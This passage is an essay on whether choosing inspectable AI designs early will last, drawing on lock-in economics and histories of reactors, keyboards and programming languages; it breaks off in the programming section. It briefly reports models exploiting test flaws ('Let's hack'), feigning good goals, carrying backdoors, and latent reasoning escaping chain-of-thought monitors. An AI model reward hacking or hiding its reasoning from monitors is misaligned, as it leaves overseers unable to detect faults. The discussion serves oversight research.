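# Path dependence in AI training paradigms and the window for choosing inspectable designs

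## What it means to choose an inspectable design early

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. This matters for AI because developers can choose designs that are more or less inspectable, meaning that people can find out what a system is computing through readable reasoning, separable modules or interpretable internals. If early choices shape later ones, developers who pick an inspectable design now may make much more powerful future systems easier to oversee. Otherwise, developers will drop it as soon as an opaque design performs better, and the early choice will have helped oversight for a few years at most.

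A neural network's architecture is its fixed structure, meaning its parts and how information flows between them. Its training regime is the data, objectives and feedback that set its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The design paradigm is the combination of architecture and training regime that most frontier developers use at a given time. In 2026, that is a transformer trained first on human text and then with reinforcement learning.

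### How a transformer writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a new token, a transformer turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a further operation transforms the result. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again from the first layer.

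Inside one such pass, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. Information from a top layer can reach a lower one only through the token the model has just written. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can do before it has to write something, much as a person multiplying 4,817 by 2,936 has to write down the partial products at some point. The model writes its intermediate steps in its chain of thought (CoT), the text it produces for itself while working towards an answer. Developers adopted chains of thought because they made models better at hard problems, and it was luck that they also helped overseers.

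*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the cap as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through a human-readable step. In an ordinary transformer, this depth grows with the number of layers and only very slowly with the length of the text. Other architectures raise the cap. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing a token. A model with a continuous chain of thought feeds its final layer's numbers back in as its next input instead of writing a token. Multi-step reasoning in a network's internal numbers rather than in text is called latent reasoning or, more loosely, "neuralese".

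### What the two stages of training do

Even if a model has to write something down, people may not be able to read it. In principle, the model could use the word "river" to mean "carry the three". Pretraining is the main reason this hasn't happened so far. In this stage, the training software adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it gives to each next token in human text. A network that gets good at this has learned to use words roughly as people use them, a tendency researchers call the natural-language prior.

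Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it produces itself. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program or another model scores the answer (for instance by running the code in it), and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring sequences more likely. Because the score usually depends only on the answer, the model isn't rewarded for making its chain of thought look good, which is a large part of why overseers find it informative. However, this also means the model has no incentive to keep its chain of thought in plain English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but warn that this may change if developers scale it up a lot.

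### Three kinds of inspectability

Overseers can inspect current models by reading their reasoning. For example, a model asked to repair a program may instead exploit a flaw in the tests that score its work. Models that do this often write that they are doing it in their chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading such text.

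Modular construction divides the work among parts that people can examine one at a time. An agent might consist of one language-model call that drafts a plan, separate calls that carry out the steps, and another that checks the results, with plain text passing between them. An auditor can read this text and test or replace each part separately. A more ambitious version builds the divisions into the model's architecture. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), whose title refers to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, argues for such compartments on the grounds that monitors will need signals that a model doesn't report on its own.

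Designers can also make a model's internals interpretable from the start. For example, they can require a network that reads knee X-rays to first score named findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and then compute its diagnosis only from those scores. A doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis can see which finding led to it. Post-hoc interpretability methods instead explain the internals of a trained network that nobody designed to be interpretable.

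A design can have one of these properties and lack the others. A model that reasons in clear English still computes each word using numbers that nobody can easily read, and it may not write down all of its reasoning. An agent with clearly separated modules may have an opaque network inside each one. A model without readable reasoning can sometimes still be inspected. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes latent reasoning as trading readability for efficiency, but also cites an experiment by Ramjee on a latent-reasoning model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Probes on the model's internal states detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. This is encouraging, though finding a known backdoor is much easier than finding an unexpected fault.

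### The argument for choosing early

The case for acting early rests on four premises:

1. Early investment changes the relative cost of designs. Engineers write software for the design in use, chip makers tune hardware to it, and researchers learn its quirks.
2. The advantage lasts into later systems, including ones far more capable than those that first earned it.
3. The safety property travels with the design, so that a later system of the same design is still inspectable.
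4. Returning to the inspectable design later costs more than staying with it now.

Computer chips are the usual example of how investment gives some AI designs an advantage over others. Graphics processors came out of the video game industry, neural networks that suited them did well, and Nvidia and Google then built hardware around the operations those networks use.

The strength of the argument depends on the safety tax and the switching cost. The safety tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by using a safer design instead of the best-performing one. The switching cost is the one-off expense of moving to another design, including retraining, new software, new hardware and lost expertise. Lock-in occurs when the switching cost is more than any adopter expects to gain by leaving the current design. *What is lock-in?* stresses that the design a market settles on is not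 necessarily the best one.

Economists have formal models of this, but simple arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *S* be the switching cost and *G* the future gain a developer expects from using an opaque rival that performs better. A developer that already has the inspectable design gives up *G* by keeping it. A developer that has moved to the rival loses *G* + *S* by returning. Returning therefore means a larger loss than having stayed with the inspectable design whenever *S* is above zero, but whether *S* is large enough to matter is an open question. *S* also protects the inspectable design in a field that starts with it, because leaving is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *S*. The window of choice is the period in which developers can still choose or keep a design at a loss they will accept.

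The assumption that keeping a design also keeps its safety benefits deserves more scrutiny. Developers could keep the transformer for another ten years and still lose the readable reasoning they chose it for, if heavier reinforcement learning erodes the ordinary meanings of the words in its chain of thought. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* describes this process as already under way and predicts that models will load more meanings onto each token than normal English does. A stable architecture does preserve the model's need to write out its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that monitoring is possible only because frontier models put their reasoning into text, and that a move to latent architectures would undo it unless other methods provided similar insight.

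### The objection from competition

Most sceptics accept that investment gives an approach an advantage but deny that the advantage lasts. They think developers will adopt a sufficiently better rival regardless of past investment. In the terms above, they expect *G* to outgrow *S*. The history of machine learning has good examples of this. *Headroom for AI development* notes that speech recognition researchers spent decades on hidden Markov models, a statistical method, before deep learning displaced them. Deep learning also displaced support vector machines, an earlier way of sorting data into classes, and transformers displaced convolutional networks. The essay suggests that transformers may be displaced too.

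Those older methods had their own experts and software, and were still replaced. But decades is a long time, and a design that holds for even five years might cover the systems that worry people most, so the strength of the objection depends on how soon a better rival will arrive. And if performance decides everything, an inspectable design can also win, provided somebody makes it good enough.

If post-hoc methods could read any network, choosing an inspectable design early would hardly matter for safety. Some interpretability researchers favour these methods because even a model that writes out its reasoning does much of its computing internally. But Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that using such methods to oversee agents dependably would take further breakthroughs.

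### Deciding before the evidence is in

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Nobody knows how hard it will be for systems well beyond the present ones, and much of the evidence that could settle the question will come from building them. Developers have to fix the number of layers and the routes that information can take before an expensive training run, but they can test the model's behaviour only once the model exists. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) presents a version of the measure that requires only the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment, so developers can calculate it before training and use it to decide what to train. Because it is calculated so early, it can't show how readable the model's reasoning will be after ordinary post-training.

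An inspectable design therefore works somewhat like insurance. If alignment proves easy, developers who kept the design will have borne the safety tax for little benefit. If it proves hard, readable reasoning is one of the few ways they could find out in time, since models that feign good goals often reveal it in their chain of thought. Developers who drop the design also lose part of the evidence on whether dropping it was safe.

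### Where the question came from

The general idea is older than language models. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) thought that preventing the development of a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", and called this differential technological development. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before its offensive uses. *Differential technological development*, a later essay, quotes the same principle from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the present dispute, Bostrom's hope of changing the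 order supports choosing a design early, while his view of bans suggests that a profitable opaque design will arrive anyway.

One objection to this kind of planning, put to AI safety researchers in 2018, is that their field might face a "paradigmatic gap", because its solutions rely on features of current machine learning that may not last, such as gradient-based learning or the split between training a system and deploying it. An analogy is New York in the 1890s, which had over a hundred thousand horses. A sensible planner would have worked on removing the manure, but cars then made both the problem and its remedies obsolete, and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which no planner of the horse era could have foreseen. The resulting advice was to prefer work that stays useful whether or not a given feature survives. Chain-of-thought monitoring does badly by that standard, because it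 depends on models having to think in words.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) argued that people who foresaw the importance of electricity or the printing press could still have done little to change its long-run course. His talk prompted a forum question asking for concrete examples of lock-in in AI research. The most relevant example came from deep reinforcement learning, where researchers usually wrote the reward function (the rule that scores an agent's behaviour) by hand. They might grow comfortable with this, textbooks and software libraries would follow, and safer methods that learn the goal from people would look esoteric. The questioner called this a weak example, expecting researchers to switch to a learned reward as soon as DeepMind showed that it worked better. Matthijs Maas, answering in 2022, offered the "hardware lottery", in which ideas win because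 they suit the available chips, but added that it hadn't really been a permanent lock-in.

By 2023, one specific candidate for the safer path was to build agents that solve tasks through chains of thought and steps that people can follow. Supporters argued that humans could judge each step, and that a given level of ability would require weaker individual models, which would have less room for hidden aims. Critics replied that breaking tasks into readable steps barely helped performance at the time, and that the fastest route to capable agents was to train them end to end in complicated environments, which would move the planning inside the network. Supporters instead expected the gap between what models could do with and without written reasoning to grow.

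Both sides were partly right. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning on outcomes, and their models kept writing out their reasoning. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* reports that models' ability without a chain of thought rose for years at about half the rate of their ability with one, until GPT-6 Astra appeared to break the pattern.

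## Economic models of technological lock-in

The case for choosing early assumes that a design's head start lasts. Economists have studied when this happens, mostly for machines and consumer goods. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model, in which two technologies compete and each improves as more people adopt it. Arthur showed that a market can settle on the worse technology, and that chance events near the start can decide which one wins.

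### Arthur's model

A technology has increasing returns when its adoption makes it more valuable to later adopters. Often this is because engineers learn what to fix as the technology is used. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once they had spent time in the air. Adoption by others can also add value directly. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, points out that a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same one. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, has decreasing returns, because builders use up the best dam sites first.

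Arthur imagined a long line of buyers who each own an outdated machine. When a machine wears out, its owner replaces it with technology A or technology B, whichever is worth more at that moment, and keeps the new one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

Take a buyer who prefers B. Let *nA* and *nB* be the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, *a* and *b* what each would be worth to this buyer with no earlier adopters, and *s* the value that each earlier adopter adds. Then A is worth *a* + *s*·*nA* and B is worth *b* + *s*·*nB*. The buyer goes against their own taste and picks A when the first sum is larger, which happens when

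*nA* − *nB* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

With the illustrative values *a* = 8, *b* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 4:

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Value of A to this buyer | Value of B to this buyer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 5 | 3 | 10.5 | 11.5 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Either |
| 8 | 3 | 12 | 11.5 | A |

When A leads by four adopters, people who would otherwise prefer B are indifferent between the two. Once one more person adopts A, everyone afterward chooses it, including those who would have preferred B, and each sale widens the lead.

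Until that point, A's lead rises by one when a supporter of A buys and falls by one when a supporter of B does, like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. If A's supporters have mirror-image tastes, B takes the market once it is five ahead. One technology is practically certain to get five ahead, after 25 purchases on average (assuming that indifferent buyers follow their own taste). An observer who knows everybody's tastes can therefore predict that one technology will win, but not which. If A's supporters valued A at 12 instead of 10, however, B would have to get nine ahead to win them over, and A would win 9 times out of 14. Committed early supporters therefore help a design even if they are no more numerous than its rival's.

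The model also shows why the outcome is easier to influence early. When A leads by five, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 per buyer is enough to bring B's supporters back. At a lead of twenty, the subsidy must be more than 8, and at a lead of a hundred, more than 48. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should intervene at the outset, but warned that it may be hard to tell which technology deserves the help.

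A newcomer can still beat the leader. After forty adoptions, A is worth 28 to a buyer who would have got 8 from it at the start, so that buyer will still choose a newcomer worth more than 28 to them from its first day. In the simple version of the model, this threshold keeps rising because each adopter adds the same amount. But Arthur noted that if the gains from experience run out and the two technologies level off at different values, they can share the market. People who doubt that the transformer will last are in effect predicting that more experience with it will stop adding value, or that some rival will be good enough to win anyway.

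### How well the model fits frontier AI

Arthur assumed an infinite pool of buyers, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. With so few buyers, lock-in by chance is unlikely. If six companies each chose once by coin toss, the chance that either technology would get five ahead is 1 in 16. However, these companies choose again with every model they train, and their preferences persist. If three always favoured A and three always favoured B, neither technology would ever get far ahead. If four favoured A, it would be five ahead by the end of the third generation of models at the latest. In a small industry, the outcome therefore depends less on luck than on what particular companies want, and one company changing its mind can decide it.

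Arthur also assumed that adoption is permanent, whereas AI developers retrain constantly. When they are replacing a model's weights anyway, the old weights give them no reason to keep its design. This lowers the switching cost, because the developer would have paid for a training run in any case. But lock-in in Arthur's model comes from accumulated experience, which makes the leading technology the better buy for each new customer, rather than from buyers being stuck with old machines. A developer who chooses a design every six months has more chances to switch than one who chooses once, but may still find each time that the familiar design, with its software and tuned hardware, is the better choice.

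A further assumption is that nobody owns either technology or sells it at a loss to build a following. But AI companies own their designs and keep many of the details secret. This secrecy makes one company's experience less useful to its competitors, so different companies could settle on different designs. Ownership also lets a company absorb early losses to get a new design past the threshold. That probably favours opaque designs, since their owner can sell better performance directly, while the owner of an inspectable design can charge only for as much inspection as customers want.

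Finally, buyers in Arthur's model can't wait, and they don't care what later buyers do. AI developers can test a rival design on small models while selling products built on the old one, which makes a switch less risky. But they also anticipate each other's choices, and Arthur found in the published version of his model that this can make lock-in worse. A company that expects talent and tools to flow to one design has a reason to adopt it now, even if it sees merit in the alternative.

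### When is lock-in a mistake?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accepted that early choices shape later ones but thought that their colleagues were too quick to conclude that markets get stuck with bad technologies. They distinguished three claims:

- First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
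- Second-degree path dependence involves a choice that people later regret, but that was reasonable given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count this as inefficient.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people end up with a worse outcome even though a feasible way to recognise and reach a better one exists, or existed when they chose.

Only third-degree path dependence is a problem for standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because avoidable mistakes are also opportunities for profit. They illustrate this with one of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers have the same tastes. The first buyer would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so they choose A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer. But B improves faster with use, and would have been worth more than A once it had more than thirty adopters.

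Whether this is a mistake depends on who knows about it. If the buyers know, and expect many others to buy, they can all pick B from the start. If nobody knows, nobody could have done better. If only a few people know, they can buy the rights to B, subsidise its first users, and recover the money from later ones. Landowners can do the same by offering cheap leases to the first firms in a new district and charging more once others want to be near them.

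Their main historical evidence is home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The competing VHS format used a larger cassette, which could record for longer. RCA started selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Beta. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. This is a good counterexample to the idea that any early lead is decisive. But two years is a short head start, and most households had no recorder to replace when VHS arrived. The case is therefore weaker evidence about designs with a decade of investment behind them.

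The claim that lock-in is rare has drawn several replies. According to the Wikipedia article *Path dependence*, Vergne and Durand qualified the claim by specifying the conditions under which researchers can test path dependence theory empirically. Arthur had already seen a difficulty with ownership as a remedy. Latecomers can easily get around rights over a narrow variant of a technology, while rights over a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, discourage others from exploring it. In a model by Robin Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about it, so people may never try the better option enough to learn that it is better. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can't be sure how a new architecture performs at full scale until one of them pays for a large training run.

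The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a change like any other cost. If getting everyone to switch would be too expensive, they don't call the failure to switch a mistake. By this standard, a market could keep a design that everybody regrets and still count as efficient. The standard is reasonable for judging markets, but it doesn't tell us whether an early choice of AI design will last. Second-degree path dependence is enough for such a choice to last.

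Their argument is weakest where the people who would gain from a better choice can't pay for it. They acknowledge that writers on path dependence point to missing markets and to affected people who are not yet born, and both are relevant to the oversight of powerful AI. However, a few companies should be able to coordinate much more easily than millions of typists or video buyers. If developers abandon readable reasoning and come to regret it, they couldn't easily plead ignorance, because researchers have already warned them of the danger. The debate over whether the mistake was avoidable would then depend on whether a workable agreement had been available.

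### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that society usually learns what it needs to know about a technology too late. Early on, people can still change the technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* says the delay arises because many effects become visible only as companies deploy a technology at scale and it becomes embedded in social and economic life.

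Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are cheap to reverse. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost, and recommended options with low fixed costs when the control cost is unknown. He also wanted societies to keep several technologies available so that they wouldn't depend on one. In his case studies, which included nuclear power and the space shuttle, he found that technologies are hard to correct when they have long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has most of these features, although developers replace models far more often than utilities replace reactors. He saw competition as another obstacle, because rivals can end up optimising the same design and stop exploring alternatives.

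Critics object that the Collingridge dilemma divides a technology's life too neatly into early and late, when people can also raise problems midway, while a design is still changing. The objection has some force for AI, where each new model is another chance to change course. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge didn't explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could get real influence over it.

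Giving up an inspectable design worsens both halves of the dilemma because it delays knowledge of the harms and makes control more expensive.

### When a developer will leave

A company that already has an inspectable design can decide whether to leave it with a fairly simple calculation. Suppose a better-performing opaque rival would earn it an extra *g* a year for *T* years, and that it discounts future money at a rate *i*. The discounted gain is

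*G* = *g*/(1 + *i*) + *g*/(1 + *i*)² + … + *g*/(1 + *i*)^*T*.

The switching cost *S* and the value *V* that the company itself puts on being able to inspect its models offset this. The company leaves when *G* > *S* + *V*. Liebowitz and Margolis describe similar reasoning in factories, where a firm keeps inferior equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running the replacement.

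If the rival brings in an extra $30 million a year for three years and the discount rate is 10%, *G* is about $75 million. With *S* at $50 million and *V* at $10 million, the company switches. If it expects something better to replace the rival after two years, *G* falls to about $52 million and the company keeps its existing design. Rapid progress in AI can therefore keep an existing design in place, because developers have less time to earn back the cost of each switch. Competitors' choices may also change *g*, which makes the decision a game between developers.

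*V* is greater than zero because readable reasoning helps engineers find faults, and some customers may pay more for a system they can audit. But much of the benefit of inspection goes to people who have no dealings with the developer, such as the potential victims of an accident that inspection prevents. Economists call this an externality. If the benefit to outsiders in the example is worth $100 million, leaving costs society as a whole $160 million and gains it $75 million. The developer still leaves, because it comes out $15 million ahead and doesn't have to pay for the $100 million that outsiders lose.

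The public could in principle pay the developer a little over $15 million to stay and still come out far ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis expect people to find deals like this. However, each member of the public has only a tiny stake and can hope that others will pay, and future generations can't pay at all. A government could act for them by making developers liable for more of the harm their models cause, which would raise *V*.

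### What it is worth to keep the option

These calculations treat the value of inspection as known, but it depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they asked whether to build on wild land that people might later wish they had kept. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't mind risk.

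A made-up example shows why. Developing a forest yields 2 now and 10 later, for a total of 12. Preserving it yields nothing now and later either 20, with probability 0.4, or nothing. That averages 8, so a planner who goes by averages builds at once. But a planner who waits learns the forest's value before deciding. She keeps it if it is worth 20 and otherwise builds and gets 10, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, more than the 12 from building now. Without the new information, the best she could do after waiting is to build and get 10. Economists call the extra 4 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn.

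Dropping an inspectable AI design differs from clearing a forest in that developers can probably get the design back at some price. Say that alignment proves hard with probability *p*, that inspectability is then worth *B*, and that returning to it costs *K*. If alignment proves easy, a developer who dropped the design has lost nothing. If it proves hard, the developer either pays *K* to return or goes without and loses *B*, whichever is cheaper. The expected loss from dropping the design, and so the value of keeping it, is

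*p* · min(*K*, *B*).

With the illustrative values *p* = 0.3 and *B* = 100, keeping the design is worth 6 if returning to it costs 20, and 18 if returning costs 60. If returning costs 200, nobody would do it, and keeping the design is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. The value of keeping the design therefore rises in proportion to the cost of returning, until that cost reaches *B* and returning is no longer worthwhile.

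The developer should keep the design if its safety tax is less than this value. With a tax of 10, the developer should keep the design if returning to it later would cost 200, but drop it if returning would cost 20. When returning costs 20, the prospect of learning more counts against choosing the design early. A developer who had to decide once and for all would keep it, because the expected benefit of 30 exceeds the tax of 10, but one who can wait for evidence and return for 20 does better to drop it. The bias towards preservation in Arrow and Fisher's analysis depends on an irreversible commitment, and it need not hold when people can pay to reverse their choice.

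But this assumes that developers will notice when alignment is hard, which is less likely if they have given up one of their main ways of noticing. Suppose that without the inspectable design they have a 50% chance of finding out in time, and lose the full 100 if they don't. Then even with a return cost of 20, keeping the design is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 18, three times the earlier figure and well above the tax of 10.

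The cost of return will also probably rise over time. In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to revive the losing technology grows with the winner's lead, and an abandoned AI design would likewise fall further behind as engineers improved its replacement. Keeping the design is therefore worth more the longer the evidence about alignment takes to arrive. If *K* starts at 20 and grows by 15 a year, and developers are sure to notice the problem, keeping the design is worth 10.5 if the evidence arrives after one year and 24 if it arrives after four.

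## Lock-in and retrofit in reactors, keyboards and programming languages

Arthur's model shows that an early lead can decide which technology wins, but it can't show how often this happens in practice or whether people can repair a poor choice. Nuclear reactors, typewriter keyboards and programming languages are three well-documented cases, and each turned out differently.

### Reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and usually a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s they had serious rivals. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators, while Canada developed a design that uses heavy water (made with a heavier form of hydrogen) and can run on unenriched uranium.

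The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-In* (1990) that light water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because the US Navy chose them for submarines. The Navy needed a compact engine, and Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, backed a reactor cooled by pressurised water. The *Nautilus* went to sea with one in 1955. A second submarine had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but the system leaked and the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. Rickover also supervised the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a reactor adapted from a cancelled aircraft carrier project. Cowan found that by the time the other designs were ready for the market, light water was too well established for them to catch up.

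Public money helped light-water reactors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s, and that around 40% of its research went into power reactors. The government also offered European buyers loans and guaranteed fuel for American designs. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but many more orders followed. These loss-making sales strengthened light water's existing lead. In 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors for light water, despite more than a decade of experience with them.

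It is less clear whether the industry settled on the wrong reactor. Cowan treated light water as inferior, and Arthur cited the view that gas-cooled reactors would have been better given equal development. But Arthur's source was a 1981 article by Harold Agnew, who then ran a company that sold gas-cooled reactors. The rivals' records are mixed. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled plants ran years late and far over budget, and Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, was out of action so often that its owner closed it after about a decade. Their supporters can answer that light water received far more money and practice with which to fix its faults. We would expect to see this pattern if light water was locked in, but also if the rivals were simply worse.

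There is better evidence that some gas-cooled reactors are safer. In 2023, operators at Shidao Bay in China cut off the cooling to two small gas-cooled reactors, and both cooled down without help. But each has less than a tenth of the power of a large light-water reactor, and small reactors of any type are easier to cool.

Size also changed the safety of light water reactors themselves. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first around 6% of full power. Shippingport generated 60 megawatts of electricity, but by the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of more than 1,000. At that size, engineers could no longer count on the containment building to hold melted fuel, so they came to rely on emergency cooling systems. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread their instruments and throttled the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. At Fukushima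 in 2011, a tsunami knocked out power to the cooling pumps. The argument for choosing an AI design early assumes that the design will remain as safe in larger systems, but the light water design stayed in use after losing a good part of its original safety margin.

Engineers later won some of that margin back without leaving light water. Westinghouse's AP1000 stores water above the reactor, so that gravity and natural circulation can cool the fuel for 72 hours with no pumps, outside power or action by the operators. Westinghouse calculated that an AP1000 would suffer core damage about once in two million years of operation, against a US regulatory goal of no more than once in ten thousand. (These are estimates from models, and it will be a very long time before operating experience can test them.)

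*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The AP1000, a light-water reactor with gravity-fed emergency cooling, suggests that this claim is too strong, but the first one didn't start up until 2018, nearly forty years after Three Mile Island. Only two of the more than ninety reactors operating in the United States are AP1000s, and they opened about seven years late at more than twice their original budget. Owners can't rebuild older plants around gravity-fed cooling, so after Fukushima the US regulator required them to keep portable pumps and generators, which cost less but provide less protection.

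Plant owners also had less reason to pay for safety than the possible damage would suggest, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits their liability for accidents. The U.S. Department of Energy study calls the value of this protection highly uncertain, but estimates that through 2005 it was worth at least as much as the Atomic Energy Commission's entire civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972. In the terms used earlier for AI developers, the law reduced *V*, the value a company itself puts on safety.

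### Keyboards

Economists who write about lock-in usually begin with the keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the letters on his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival typewriters without these arms were appearing. Some had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of typewriters without these arms began to offer QWERTY as well.

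David attributed this to touch typing, which instructors developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists needed weeks to relearn a layout, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

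In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard layout that he claimed was faster and easier to learn. David's evidence that it was better came mainly from wartime US Navy experiments, which had supposedly shown that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. That would mean offices had passed up a large saving for decades.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed this and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They eventually found a copy of the Navy report at the headquarters of a group that promoted Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in *Reason*, describes the report's faults. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others received further training on QWERTY and gained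 28%. But the Dvorak gain was measured from the first test to the last, while the QWERTY gain was measured from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Nobody recorded how the Navy had chosen the typists. According to a later investigator, Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the trial himself.

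In 1956, Earle Strong tested the Dvorak keyboard for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account more sympathetic to the layout, gives an average of 52 hours for the typists in the Navy's trial. Strong then trained his ten typists further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. He advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training, and it kept the old keyboard.

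Twenty typists is a small sample, and later studies were no larger. Six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6% faster after 104 hours on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists were still slightly below their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours on Dvorak. Neither study gave a comparison group the same amount of extra QWERTY practice. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found a 4% advantage for Dvorak.

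The evidence suggests that the Dvorak keyboard is a few per cent faster than QWERTY, if it is faster at all. If the advantage is 4% and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist would need 2,500 hours of typing to make up the lost time, or about two and a half years at four hours each working day. A new typist wouldn't have to retrain, but would still have to find employers with Dvorak machines.

None of this rules out path dependence. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about QWERTY's origins, and supported David's claim that particular historical circumstances shaped it. Anyone can now change a computer keyboard's layout in its settings, but few people do. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak offers little. It also fits David's explanation, since the hard part was always changing typists' habits.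 Either way, the case shows that people will keep a familiar design when the alternative is at most slightly better. It is poor evidence that AI developers would keep readable reasoning if an opaque alternative were much better.

### Programming languages

Programmers at Bell Labs created the language C in the early 1970s, and C and its successor C++ became the usual choices for writing operating systems. Both give the programmer direct control of the computer's memory. If a program sets aside room for 100 characters and then receives 120, the programmer has to make sure the program doesn't write the last 20 over whatever is stored next. Programmers sometimes forget, and an attacker who controls the extra characters may be able to take over the machine. Security engineers call such mistakes memory-safety vulnerabilities.

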